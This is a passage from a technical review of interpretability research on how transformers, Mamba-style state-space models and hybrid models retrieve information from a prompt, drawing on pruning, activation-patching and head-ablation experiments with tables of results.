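Bick and colleagues repeated the pruning in Llamba-8B, which has Mamba-2 layers, and in Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has Mamba-1 layers. In each model they kept the layers up to the point where the MMLU score collapsed, but kept only a few units in the last two of those layers. For Falcon-Mamba the units are single channels, and each layer has 8,192 of them.

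| | Llama-3.1-8B | Llamba-8B | Falcon-Mamba-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of the two steps | 16 and 17 of 32 | 16 and 17 of 32 | 35 and 36 of 64 |
| Gather units kept | 1 head | 1 head | 4 channels |
| Aggregate units kept | 1 head | 2 heads | 4 channels |
| MMLU with both | 66.3% | 58.9% | 52.3% |
| MMLU without gather units | 24.4% | 42.2% | 35.9% |
| MMLU without aggregate units | 25.6% | 38.0% | 39.4% |
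| MMLU with neither | 25.6% | 29.8% | 25.0% |

Both steps matter in all three models, but they depend less on each other in the state-space models. With only one step intact, Llamba and Falcon-Mamba still scored 36% to 42%, well above guessing. Earlier layers may have brought some information to the line breaks, or the aggregate units may read some of it directly from the options.

The researchers then restricted what the remaining units could read. A gather unit could move information only within one option, to the line break at the end of that option. An aggregate unit could read only the line breaks. In the state-space models, this meant changing the hidden attention matrix. The paper reports that MMLU accuracy stayed the same in all three models.

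This is the best evidence that the two-step route is sufficient in a state-space model. If the aggregate units had needed to read the options directly, the restriction should have lowered the score. But the restriction applied only to the last two layers of each pruned model, so it doesn't show how information moved in earlier layers. Pruning had also already lowered Falcon-Mamba's score, which Bick and colleagues put at 86% of its original level with the eight channels.

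The heads are in the middle third of all three models. Llamba is weak evidence that the architectures converge on the same solution, because it was trained to imitate Llama-3.1-8B (distillation), so we would expect its layer 17 to do what Llama's layer 17 does. Falcon-Mamba was not distilled from Llama, so its two steps at about 55% of its depth are much stronger evidence, but it is only one model.

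Evidence from removing channels in Mamba-1 also needs controls. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) removed channels that specialise in the opening token from a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba-1 model, and the model could no longer find a hidden item in a text. Removing other channels of matched activation size also reduced its success rate to zero. In a Mamba-2 model of similar size, the same control left the success rate at 97% or higher. The control used one random draw, but it shows that different sets of Mamba-1 channels can look essential. A useful check for Falcon-Mamba would be to keep eight other channels of similar activation size and see whether its MMLU score also recovers.

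### Blurred patterns and weaker heads

Llama's gather and aggregate heads have sharp attention patterns, while those in Llamba and Falcon-Mamba are smoother. In the latter two models, gather heads also attend to tokens outside the option, and aggregate heads attend to the tokens next to line breaks as well as the line breaks. Bick and colleagues attribute this to the fixed-size state, which makes it hard to switch abruptly from one token to another. They judged the patterns by eye and didn't measure how much the smoothing affects performance.

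They also argue that state-space models need more heads for retrieval. Llamba needed two aggregate heads where Llama needed one, and removing 30 of Llamba's retrieval heads lowered its MMLU score only from 60.7% to 58.1%, which suggests that many weak heads each contribute to retrieval. The smaller models fit this pattern less well. Llamba-3B lost 19% of its MMLU score when ten heads were removed, while Llama-3B lost only 12%.

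Falcon-Mamba's four aggregate channels are hard to compare with one attention head, because each channel outputs one number per position while a Llama head outputs 128. By this measure, Falcon-Mamba uses fewer numbers for the second step, but it also gets a lower score.

### Putting attention back into one layer

If a few weak aggregate heads cause the gap, replacing them with attention heads should close much of it. Bick and colleagues built a version of Llamba-8B by training each layer separately to imitate the matching layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The assembled model scored 64% on the knowledge benchmarks, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, where Llama scored 67%.

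They then replaced one layer at a time with the original from Llama, without further training. Most replacements made little difference or did harm, but replacing layer 17 raised MMLU to 50%. Replacing only head L17H24 raised it to 44%, and also replacing L17H27 brought it to 50%, so these two heads account for the whole benefit of restoring the layer.

This is good evidence that the imitation of layer 17 had failed specifically at aggregation, but it doesn't show that Mamba-2 layers can't aggregate. The finished Llamba-8B has no attention heads and still scores 60.7% on MMLU, so training the layers to work together seems to remove most of the gap that the replacement test measured. Half of the original gap remained after the replacement, so other layers must contribute to it.

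The researchers also tested Zamba2-7B, a hybrid model with mostly Mamba-2 layers and a few attention layers. They chose nine attention heads in layers 47 and 59 that were especially important for MMLU and blocked them from moving information to the final position. MMLU fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while the knowledge scores stayed at about 70%. Zamba2 therefore relies on attention for the aggregate step. The experiment didn't alter the Mamba-2 heads, so it doesn't show how much they contribute or whether they could have learned the step without attention.

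The practical suggestion is to place attention where these heads form. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* builds on this suggestion by keeping a few of a transformer's retrieval heads.

### What small models learn on associative recall

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, trained small models of seven architectures from scratch, most of them with two layers, and compared them on associative recall. In this task, a prompt lists pairs of keys and values and ends with one of the keys, and the model must give that key's value. For example, the answer to "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C" is "3". The actual prompts had 32 pairs, and the vocabulary had 8,192 tokens.

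Their test is a form of activation patching:

1. They ran the original prompt and stored the vectors entering the second layer.
2. They changed the first "C" to another token, so the prompt no longer showed what goes with "C", and the probability of "3" fell.
3. They ran the changed prompt again and restored one stored vector, either at the changed key, at its value "3" or at the final "C".

If restoring the vector at "3" recovers the answer, the first layer must have moved information about the key to the value, as a previous-token head does for an induction head. If restoring the vector at the final "C" recovers it, the first layer had already retrieved the answer, a mechanism Arora and colleagues call direct retrieval. The table gives the average probability of the right answer in the largest models.

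| Architecture | Original prompt | Key changed | Restored at the value | Restored at the final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100% | 4.8% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Based (convolution and linear attention) | 98.5% | 7.4% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 84.7% |

The transformer needs both layers to solve the task, whereas Mamba solves it in the first. A one-layer Mamba model reached 96% accuracy, while a one-layer transformer failed.

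To find out what happens inside that layer, the researchers changed the span of Mamba's short convolution, which normally covers four tokens. Mamba never learned the task without the convolution, or with one that covered only the current token. It improved sharply once the convolution also covered one earlier token.

Arora and colleagues then restored the convolution's output at single positions. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task, the first layer's convolution moved information about the key to the token just after the value. Wang and colleagues found the same one-token delay in the pretrained Mamba-130M. Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba does perform induction after all. The convolution links the key to its value, and the model uses the recurrent state only to retrieve the pair.

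Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, worked out how such a layer can solve the task. They removed the gates and nonlinear functions from a one-layer Mamba and used a convolution that covers two tokens. When the layer reads "3", the convolution's output contains both "C" and "3", and the layer stores "3" under "C". When "C" appears again, the layer uses it as the query to retrieve "3". The weights of trained models had almost exactly this structure, and the model failed completely without the convolution.

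The state holds these pairs in compressed form, so they interfere with one another. If the keys have *N* components, the embeddings have *D*, the prompt contains *F* pairs and the vocabulary has *V* tokens, then for a single question

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{F+N}}-\sqrt{2\ln V}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. With 16 pairs and 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 19% accuracy when *N* and *D* are both 16, 81% when they are 32, and almost 100% when they are 64. Full Mamba models followed a curve of the same shape, with somewhat better recall. This is one reason retrieval in a state-space model can get worse as a list grows, even when the model has the right mechanism.

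### How much the two accounts disagree

Bick and colleagues reply that Arora and colleagues studied models with at most three layers on synthetic tasks, whereas their own evidence comes from pretrained models and ordinary benchmarks. Mechanisms in the small models may therefore not carry over to pretrained ones. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that they used only synthetic tasks, and one of their results supports the reply.

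In that experiment, they replaced the list of adjacent pairs with tree-structured strings, so a key and its value could be several tokens apart. Mamba normally used the same one-layer method as before. Without its convolution, it still learned this task, reaching 93.4%, but moved information about the key to the value in the first layer and retrieved it in the second. The same architecture can therefore learn either method, depending on the task and the parts available. Arora and colleagues suggest that this could explain the two steps in pretrained Mamba models. Those models have convolutions, though, so this explanation would require the convolution to be too short for the task.

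Larger models trained on text also depend less on the convolution. In *From Markov to Laplace*, removing it from a 12-layer Mamba-2 model raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, only from 21.38 to 21.46 on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is averaged over all tokens, so the error could have risen more on the few that require retrieval.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, offer a partial test on more natural text. They trained models from scratch on transcripts of speech with young children, using one token for a word in a scene description and a different token for the same word in speech. In 12-layer transformers, removing the aggregate heads, mostly in layers 7 and 8, raised the model's surprisal at the spoken word from 4.77 to 5.62. Removing random heads had no such effect, and removing the gather heads, in layers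 3 and 4, did no harm either.

This supports the second step but not the first, perhaps because a single word needs no summary. Wu and colleagues also define aggregate heads more loosely, as heads that carry information from the scene word to the position predicting the spoken word. Mamba-2 also learned to use the scene descriptions, while LSTMs did not. This is evidence that Mamba-2 and transformers share a behaviour, but because the researchers removed heads only from transformers, it doesn't show that they share a mechanism.

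Much of the disagreement may come from the length of the items. In associative recall, a key and its value are adjacent, so one convolution can join them and there is nothing else to gather. An option such as "B. Access Point" has more tokens than one convolution covers, so the model needs another way to summarise it. The key-value lists fall between these two cases. In "scallops:84", the line break comes straight after the value. A gather head would write its summary there, but so would a convolution with a one-token delay, so finding the information at the line break doesn't show which one put it there.

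### Is the weak step reading or writing?

Bick and colleagues argue that the main weakness of state-space models is in the aggregate step, which reads from the state, and attribute it to the state's fixed size. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, tested a case where size should not matter. They gave two pretrained Mamba-2 models, with 7.3 and 8 billion parameters, a name followed by a phone book. Because the name comes first, the model needs to store only the matching number and can ignore the other entries. Accuracy still fell as the phone book grew. Adding the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long phone books.

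The researchers traced the difference to the gates that control how strongly each token updates the state. When they patched the gate values for the ten digits of the right number from the run with "target" into the run without it, accuracy rose almost to the level of the run with "target". The reverse patch lowered accuracy to the level of the run without "target". Multiplying the gate values for those ten digits by a constant made the model nearly perfect.

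The gates seem to respond too late. In the 8-billion-parameter model, which has 56 layers, a probe could identify a marked entry as the right one after one or two layers. For unmarked entries, this took nearly ten, and the gates reflected it only several layers later. By then, some of the layers that should have stored the number had already processed it. Patching the gates layer by layer showed that the layers that should store the number form a continuous range in the early to middle part of the network.

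In this task, the weakness is in writing to the state, and it involves many layers rather than a few aggregate heads. This doesn't refute Bick and colleagues, whose tasks were different. In their key-value task, the question comes after the list, so the model can't know in advance what to keep. In MMLU, the question comes before the options, so late gates could contribute to failures there too, but Yarden and colleagues didn't test this. Their results show that neither the aggregate heads nor the size of the state can explain every retrieval failure. They also show that researchers can intervene precisely in large pretrained state-space models, which is necessary for resolving the dispute over the two-step mechanism.

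### An experiment that could decide

The most useful test would apply Arora and colleagues' method to pretrained models, with prompts that separate the possible locations of the summary. Each line could have extra words after the value, as in "scallops: 84 crates in the cold store today", so that the token after the value ("crates") comes several positions before the line break. A second prompt would swap the values of two keys, so that a successful patch makes the model output the other value.

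The experimenter would patch the output of one component at one position at a time. The two accounts make different predictions:

- If a gather head summarises the whole line, patching its output at the line break should change the answer. Path patching should show that the effect passes through the aggregate heads.
- If a convolution joins the key and value, patching its output near "84" should change the answer, and patching the gather head at the line break should have little effect.

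Shortening the lines until one convolution can cover a key and its value would show whether a state-space model switches from one method to the other. The experiment should use intact transformers and several intact state-space models that were not distilled from a transformer. If patching the gather heads works in both groups, they share the algorithm that Bick and colleagues describe. If the state-space models depend on the convolution even for long lines, they perform the same function in a different way, and we can infer less about how the intact models work from the resemblance found by pruning.

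## What do attention heads do when a model also has recurrent layers?

Transformers and recurrent models usually differ in training data and many design details, so it is hard to tell which differences in their behavior come from attention itself. Hybrid models avoid part of this problem because they contain both kinds of layer, trained together on the same text. In hybrids, attention heads do most of the exact retrieval from the prompt, while the recurrent state has more influence on properties such as the language of the answer. But some recurrent layers also retrieve facts, and tests that only count right answers can miss this.

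### How hybrids arrange their layers

A sequential hybrid alternates recurrent and attention layers. Qwen3.5-4B, for example, has three recurrent layers (Gated DeltaNet) for every attention layer. A parallel hybrid such as Falcon-H1 runs attention and a state-space component on the same input in every layer, then combines their outputs.

| Model | Design | Layers | Layers with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
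| Qwen3.5-4B | Sequential | 32 | 8 |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | Sequential | 38 | 12 |
| Jamba-Mini-1.6 | Sequential | 32 | 4 |
| Nemotron-H-8B | Sequential | 52 | 4 |
| Falcon-H1-3B | Parallel | 32 | 32 |

The count for Nemotron-H-8B treats each MLP as a separate layer, so only 28 of its 52 layers move information between positions.

The main reason to replace attention layers is to save memory. In Qwen3.5-4B, only a quarter of the layers have a cache that grows with the length of the text.

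The layout also limits where attention heads can act. The last two attention layers in Nemotron-H-8B are layers 29 and 40. If the model computes something in layer 30, only recurrent layers and MLPs can process it before layer 40. A parallel hybrid has attention heads at every depth, as a transformer does.

### Retrieval fails without attention

Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, removed attention heads from RecurrentGemma-2B, RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6. They tested each model on 100 needle-in-a-haystack prompts of up to 4,096 tokens, again with a hidden sentence about Dolores Park.

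To decide which heads to remove, they measured how widely each head spread its attention. If a head gives token *t* the weight *a<sub>t</sub>*, its entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t a_t \log_2 a_t$$

A head that puts all its attention on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that attends equally to 1,024 tokens has an entropy of 10 bits. In each attention layer, the researchers kept a fixed number of the lowest-entropy heads and set the outputs of the others to zero. In the main experiments, they did this only while the model wrote its answer, so every head was active while the model read the document.

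With no attention heads left, all three models scored zero. Repeating the document and question in the prompt, which can help recurrent models, did not restore retrieval. But Jamba still found the sentence almost every time when it kept only five of the 32 heads in each attention layer.

That figure doesn't hold for every hybrid. RecurrentGemma-9B got steadily worse as it lost heads and failed completely when only two of its 16 heads per layer were left. Jamba's threshold is also uncertain, because the paper puts the collapse at six heads in one passage and at four in another.

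Removing all of Jamba's attention heads hurt it much more on MMLU than on GLUE, a set of fairly simple language tests. Its score fell by about 42 points on MMLU but only 6.6 on GLUE. With five heads per layer, the MMLU score fell by about 6 points. This fits the earlier evidence that MMLU depends heavily on finding the right option in the prompt.

A second experiment changed what the heads in RecurrentGemma-2B could attend to while the model wrote its answer. The intact model scored 50.3%. The score fell to 3.7% when the heads could not attend to the hidden sentence, and rose to 85.7% when they could attend only to that sentence. Giving every token in the sentence the same attention weight also reduced the score to 3.7%. To copy a sentence, a head has to attend to the particular word that comes next, and it cannot single out that word when all the weights are equal.

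These experiments show that the models need attention for this task. Michalak and Abreu also conclude that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval, but the experiments don't establish this, because removing every attention head also changes the input to the recurrent layers. A recurrent layer that relies on attention output to look up an item will fail once the heads are removed. The score also depends only on what the model writes, so it can miss a recurrent layer's contribution if that layer makes the right answer more likely but not the top choice.

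### Separating the two memories

A hybrid model has two memories of a text, the attention cache (the stored keys and values) and the recurrent state. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had the model read a passage, removed one of the two memories, and then gave it a question. All the layers still processed the question normally, so the test measured which memory carried information forward from the passage.

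The passage contained a small dictionary of made-up entries, an instruction to answer in a certain language, or a description of a persona, such as a pirate. The persona scores in the table come from a separate language model that judged whether the answer matched the description.

| Model and task | Both memories | Attention cache only | Recurrent state only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, dictionary value | 100% | 89% | 0% |
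| Qwen3.5-4B, language | 97% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, persona | 69% | 14% | 49% |
| Falcon-H1-3B, dictionary value | 100% | 64% | 0% |
| Falcon-H1-3B, language | 94% | 1% | 79% |
| Falcon-H1-3B, persona | 71% | 6% | 28% |
| Falcon-H1-34B, dictionary value | 100% | 85% | 0% |
| Falcon-H1-34B, language | 96% | 25% | 41% |
| Falcon-H1-34B, persona | 80% | 33% | 18% |

The recurrent state failed on exact values in every model. Lists of only four to ten items gave almost the same result, so the state's size does not explain the failure. The results for language and persona vary more between models. The attention cache preserved the persona better than the recurrent state did in Falcon-H1-34B, and slightly better in Falcon-H1-7B.

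A software problem can produce a false zero in this kind of test. Many public implementations of hybrid models silently ignore a restored recurrent state if the question arrives as one block of tokens, so the model answers as if it had read nothing. Afendulev and colleagues therefore checked that restoring the state changed each model's logits. In one model it initially didn't, and they fixed this by feeding in the question one token at a time.

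Even when the software works, deleting a memory, like patching, can put the model in a state that doesn't occur in normal use. A hybrid normally fills both memories as it processes text, so it might fail only because it has never run with one full and the other empty.

A swap test answers much of this objection. The researchers prepared two passages that had different dictionary values for the same key and instructions to answer in different languages. They combined the attention cache from the first passage with the recurrent state from the second, then asked the model for the key's value. Both memories were full and came from ordinary passages with the same format. The model answered fluently, giving the value from the first passage in the language of the second, whereas it should have answered poorly if the unfamiliar combination had confused it.

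The value matched the attention cache in every model to within rounding. The language matched the recurrent state at least 99% of the time in Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, 87% to 89% of the time in Falcon-H1-7B, and 71% to 72% of the time in Falcon-H1-34B.

The swap shows which memory determines the answer when the two disagree, but the other memory may still contain the information. With only its attention cache, Qwen3.5-9B was 90% accurate at naming the language it was supposed to use, but it gave the name in English. The cache therefore contained the instruction, even though the model didn't follow it.

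The test also doesn't show which layers computed the stored information as the model processed the passage. In Qwen3.5-4B, most attention layers compute their keys and values from a residual stream that recurrent layers have already changed, so some of the information in the attention cache may come from recurrent layers.

The recurrent state does seem to preserve something closer to the general meaning of a text. In one test, the model was given a list of words such as "bed", "rest" and "pillow" and asked whether "sleep" was in it. With only the recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly said yes for 87% of related words like "sleep", compared with 10% of unrelated words. With only the attention cache, it made neither mistake. Qwen3.5-27B showed no such difference between the two types of memory, wrongly accepting 29% of related words with either one.

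When Zamba2 and Hymba learn a task from examples, most of the benefit of steering comes from attention heads. A requested language and a task shown by examples both affect how the model should respond, but they seem to depend on different components in these hybrids. The division between attention and recurrence is therefore more complicated than one between facts and instructions.

### Longer documents and harder questions

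In *Balancing Memory Pathways*, Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested models on six sets of questions about texts that averaged 84,000 tokens. To test attention alone, they reset the recurrent state between the text and the question. To test recurrence alone, they stopped attention from crossing that boundary.

Qwen3.5-4B answered 30.2% of the questions correctly when it could use both attention and the recurrent state, 20.2% with only attention, and 5.1% with only the recurrent state. Attention was much more useful, but blocking the recurrent route still reduced the number of correct answers by a third. Some of that loss may come from the unfamiliar combination of memories, which this experiment can't rule out because it didn't include a swap.

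The loss in accuracy depended on the kind of question. With only attention, the model kept 63% of its accuracy on questions whose answer appeared word for word in the document, and 46% on the others. It kept 60% when one piece of evidence was enough and 50% when it had to combine several. Recurrent layers therefore seem to matter more when the model can't simply copy the answer.

Ordinary fine-tuning on such questions raised overall accuracy to 34.6% and attention-only accuracy to 25.0%, while recurrent-only accuracy stayed at about 5%. Lee and colleagues then added a training objective that hid the document from attention, so the model had to answer from the recurrent state. This raised Qwen3.5-4B's average accuracy by a further 3.9 points when it could use both routes, and also made the recurrent route more useful on its own. How a hybrid model divides work between attention and recurrence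 therefore depends partly on its training, and a low recurrent-only score doesn't show the limit of what its recurrent layers can do.

### Following a key from layer to layer

Kale and colleagues asked which layers take part in retrieval at each step, using questions that require two lookups. Suppose the prompt says that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden. To answer "Where is the ball?", the model first has to work out "Alice", which isn't in the question, and then use it as a computed key to find her location.

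They copied the residual stream at the final position from one prompt, the donor, into the same layer of another, the recipient. In the donor, the ball belongs to Alice, and her location, the office, is in row 14. In the recipient, the question is about a pen, and Alice is in the garden, Bob is in the kitchen (row 14) and Carol is in the hall.

| What the copied vector carries | Place the recipient should now favour |
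|---|---|
| The donor's finished answer | Office |
| The key, "Alice" | Garden |
| A pointer to row 14 | Kitchen |

None of the three predicts the hall, so it serves as a reference. A patch can raise or lower the scores of all the places together, and subtracting the change for the hall removes this shared effect:

$$\text{key effect} = \Delta\,\text{logit(garden)} - \Delta\,\text{logit(hall)}$$

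For example, if the patch raises the garden's logit by 1.5 and the hall's by 0.4, the key effect is 1.1. The researchers varied the key, the row and the roles of the places across 200 sets of facts, so a general bias toward the word "garden" would not produce the effect. Their main experiments used the same design, with letter codes and numbers in place of people and places.

In Nemotron-H-8B, the key effect grew until the input of layer 40, the last attention layer, where it reached 1.13, compared with 0.36 for the row pointer. When the researchers instead copied the vector from just after layer 40, the key effect disappeared and the donor's own answer rose sharply, because layer 40 had already used the key to find the answer.

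They repeated this at every layer in 12 models, including transformers and both kinds of hybrid. In every model, the key effect was largest just before the layer where the answer rose most. Sequential hybrids concentrated this step in about two attention layers, while models with attention in every layer spread it over roughly three to eight. In Llama-3.1-8B, most of the rise occurred in layers 16 to 24, starting close to the gather and aggregate heads in layers 16 and 17. In Nemotron-H-8B, the rise started at layer 29, inside the middle third of the model, but was largest at layer 40, well above that third.

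### Recurrent layers carry the key and attention heads use it

To find out what recurrent layers contribute before this point, Kale and colleagues prepared a second donor in which the ball belongs to Bob. They ran the Alice donor but replaced the outputs of chosen recurrent layers at the final position with those from the Bob donor. Then they copied the resulting vector into the recipient as before.

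In Nemotron-H-8B, replacing the outputs of recurrent layers 28, 33 and 39 together reduced the key effect for "Alice" to 10% of normal. Replacing the outputs of three other recurrent layers, which had seemed to contribute little to the key, left 72%. In Granite-H, a 40-layer hybrid with four attention layers, replacing the output of layer 24 alone left only 18%. The chosen recurrent layers are therefore necessary for carrying "Alice" to the attention layer.

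The evidence that these layers can supply "Bob" is weaker. In Nemotron-H-8B, the chosen layers produced 31% of the normal effect for Bob, but the comparison layers produced 26%. The swap also doesn't show that recurrent layers identified the key. In all five sequential hybrids, a probe's reading of the key improved most across an attention layer, so attention may have identified "Alice" before the recurrent layers carried it forward.

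Next, the researchers tested the heads in the attention layer where the answer rose most. They recorded how much each head's output changed after the transplant, then added only those changes to an otherwise normal run of the recipient. They chose eight of the 32 heads using separate examples.

| Model and attention layer | Key effect from eight heads alone | Key effect with all heads in the layer held at normal outputs |
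|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B, layer 40 | About 100% | About 0% |
| Granite-H, layer 35 | 69–75% | About 0% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, layer 33 | 93–96% | 36–39% |

The eight heads outperformed every random set of eight in all three models. The heads have to read the recipient's own facts to turn "Alice" into "garden", rather than just pass on an answer from the donor, because replacing the outputs of the layer's heads with those they had produced in the donor removed most of the key effect.

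Nemotron-3-Nano-30B keeps part of the effect without layer 33 because it has a later attention layer, layer 42. The key effect falls after layer 33, rises again, mostly at recurrent layer 37, and falls again after layer 42. To test whether layer 37 supplies the key again, the researchers first weakened the earlier key. Replacing layer 37's output then removed 64% of the remaining lookup at layer 42, while the same change at another recurrent layer had no effect. So a recurrent layer can make a key available again after attention has used it.

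### Recurrent layers can also look up an answer

So far, recurrent layers have carried the key and attention heads have done the lookup. Most sequential hybrids also have recurrent layers above their last attention layer. No attention layer can use the output of these layers, so any retrieval in them must come from recurrence. Kale and colleagues tested whether these layers can look up a fact in their own state.

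They applied the paired state replacement described earlier to these upper layers as the model processed "Where is the ball?" One version of the replacement prompt put Alice in the garden and Bob in the kitchen, and the other swapped their locations. Both versions asked about Carol's cup, whose location was the same in each. If the upper recurrent layers look up Alice's location, the second version should make "kitchen" more likely than the first does.

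This happened in four of the seven hybrids. In Nemotron-H-8B, exchanging the two locations multiplied the odds of "kitchen" over "garden" by 2.7. The smallest of the four effects was a factor of 1.3, in Nemotron-3-Nano-30B. Exchanging two locations unrelated to the question changed the odds in Nemotron-H-8B by a factor of only 1.06. When the researchers moved the facts to different rows, the answer depended on Alice and not on the row, so the layers were looking up the location by its key.

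Multiplying the odds by 2.7 may still leave the answer unchanged. Suppose the model gives "garden" a probability of 90% and "kitchen" 3%, so the odds of "kitchen" against "garden" are 1 to 30. The exchange raises them to about 1 to 11, and the model still answers "garden". In the experiment, attention had usually put the right answer well ahead before the upper layers acted. When the researchers left out the last attention layer's update at the final position, the share of cases in which the exchanged location became the top choice rose by 22 percentage points in Nemotron-H-8B, but by only 1.4 points in Nemotron-3-Nano-30B.

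The upper recurrent layers are not essential in normal use, since replacing their outputs with averages only lowered Nemotron-H-8B's accuracy from 69.8% to 67.3%. In this model, the exchange had a clear effect when the answer was a place but almost none when it was a room number, and the researchers don't know why.

Three hybrids, RecurrentGemma-9B, Nemotron-H-47B and Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, showed no effect. RecurrentGemma-9B's state, unlike Mamba-2's, has no key-value pairs to look up, which may explain its result. But the other two use Mamba-2 layers, as do the four models that showed the effect, so the architecture isn't the full explanation. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 showed the effect even though its developers made it by pruning and distilling Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2.

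These results limit the claim that retrieval in hybrids depends exclusively on attention. They don't contradict the zero scores that Michalak and Abreu found for RecurrentGemma and Jamba, because RecurrentGemma-9B showed no recurrent retrieval here either and this experiment didn't include Jamba. But they show that a model can lose all its accuracy without attention even if its recurrent layers can retrieve. In Nemotron-H-8B, attention had already helped produce the key, so removing attention everywhere would take away what the recurrent layers need for their lookup.

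Likewise, the zero scores with only a recurrent state show that this state wasn't enough to produce an exact value, but it could still have influenced the output probabilities. A better description is that attention does most of the retrieval and usually determines the answer, while recurrent layers help carry the key and, in some hybrids, also look up the answer themselves.

### Building a hybrid around ten attention heads

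If a few attention heads do most of the retrieval, it should be possible to keep those heads and replace the rest. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* tests this on Llama-3.2-1B, a transformer with 16 layers and 512 heads. The researchers removed each head in turn and measured the drop in accuracy on lists of key-value pairs. They kept the heads whose removal reduced accuracy most, replaced the others with recurrent heads similar to those in Mamba-2, and trained the resulting hybrid to imitate a transformer.

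The table gives two group scores as a percentage of the original model's average, along with accuracy on two of the retrieval-heavy tests. The last row shows a transformer that went through similar training but kept all its attention heads.

| Attention heads kept | Knowledge tests, share of original | Retrieval-heavy tests, share of original | Key-value lists | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101.4% | 49.2% | 13.2% | 39.2% |
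| 5 | 100.1% | 88.3% | 90.0% | 40.3% |
| 10 | 101.3% | 95.0% | 99.0% | 42.1% |
| 20 | 101.9% | 95.8% | 99.3% | 43.0% |
| 512 | 103.0% | 98.2% | 99.4% | 45.0% |

Ten attention heads, or 2% of the total, were enough to recover 95% of the original model's performance on the retrieval-heavy tests. The same procedure with ten heads recovered 96.4% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Scores on knowledge tests hardly depended on the number of attention heads, so the recurrent heads could replace attention for those tests.

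The 95% figure is somewhat inflated because the key-value lists are both one of the five retrieval-heavy tests and the task used to choose the heads. Without that test, the hybrid with ten attention heads scores about 93% of the original's average, compared with 66% for the version with none. Most of the remaining gain comes from extracting information from web pages, where accuracy rose from 27.7% to 71.1%. MMLU rose only from 39.2% to 42.1%, compared with 46.0% for the original.

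Retrieval performance depends on where the attention heads are as well as how many there are. Other versions kept every head in three of the 16 layers, 96 in total, and recovered between 82.1% and 95.5% of the original's retrieval performance, depending on which three layers they used. The three layers in the best version included 4 and 9, which contain L4H4 and L9H25, the two heads that mattered most for the key-value lists. Eight of the ten retained heads in the smaller hybrid are in layers 5 to 10, the middle third of the model.

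The choice of ten heads may be partly arbitrary. In the original model, removing L9H25 reduced accuracy on the ranking task to 6.1%. Accuracy was 14.4% without the sixth-ranked head and 16.8% without the twentieth, a gap small enough that a slightly different set of prompts could have changed much of the order.

Recurrent heads still took part in retrieval after this training, even in a model built to leave retrieval to a few attention heads. The researchers removed heads one at a time from a hybrid with 20 attention heads and 492 recurrent ones. Removing any one of 11 attention heads or five recurrent heads lowered accuracy on the key-value lists to below 70%, and removing one recurrent head in layer 9 lowered it to 1.6%. Shrinking each recurrent head's state also lowered accuracy on the lists, from 99.3% with 64 numbers per channel to 90.0% with eight and 72.6% with four.

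### Choosing heads by patching

The previous method ranked heads by removing them. Tan, Chen and colleagues (*HydraHead*, 2026) instead used activation patching to decide which heads should keep attention in Qwen3-1.7B, a transformer with 28 layers and 448 heads. They gave the model pairs of documents that differed only in the answer, such as a hidden number. They patched each head's output from the second document into the run on the first and measured how much the logit difference fell.

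They held the outputs of later attention layers at their original values so that self-repair could not hide a head's effect. This measures only direct effects. They then used path patching to find the heads that feed into the heads with direct effects, and repeated the process until they found no new contributions.

Only 29 heads, or 6.5%, had an effect of at least 1% of the gap between the two runs. Ten layers contained both important heads and heads that seemed safe to replace, so choosing whole layers to keep or replace would keep some unnecessary heads or lose some that the model needed. Disabling the top few heads made retrieval accuracy collapse, while disabling the same number of random heads did little harm.

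The hybrids kept attention in 25% of the heads and used Gated DeltaNet in the others. The table compares ways of choosing which heads keep attention. It shows average accuracy at finding one hidden item, both in texts within the original model's length limit and in longer ones.

| How the heads were chosen | 16K–32K tokens | 64K–256K tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At random across the whole model | 59.4% | 33.0% |
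| At random, with the same number in every layer | 87.1% | 65.3% |
| By patching, with the same number in every layer | 91.1% | 65.2% |
| By patching across the whole model | 98.7% | 81.7% |

Tan and colleagues say this supports choosing individual heads instead of layers. But when every layer kept the same number of attention heads, choosing the best ones improved accuracy by only four points on the shorter texts and made no difference on the longer ones. Most of the advantage came from letting some layers keep more heads than others, so how the heads were distributed across layers mattered at least as much as which heads were chosen within a layer.

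These hybrids also needed well over 29 attention heads. They kept 112, and halving that number reduced accuracy on the shorter texts from 98.7% to 81.4%. Keeping at least one attention head in every layer raised it to 88.7%. A patching score can identify heads that matter in the original transformer, but it doesn't show how many attention heads the model will need after recurrent heads replace the rest.

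The two methods also found important heads at different depths. In Llama-3.2-1B, most of the heads that mattered were in the middle third. In Qwen3-1.7B, the patching method kept few attention heads in layers 0 to 17, and most were in the last ten layers, above the middle third. The difference could come from the models, the methods or both, because patching for direct effects tends to find heads close to the output, while removing a head measures its total effect. Running both methods on the same model would show how much of the difference comes from the method.
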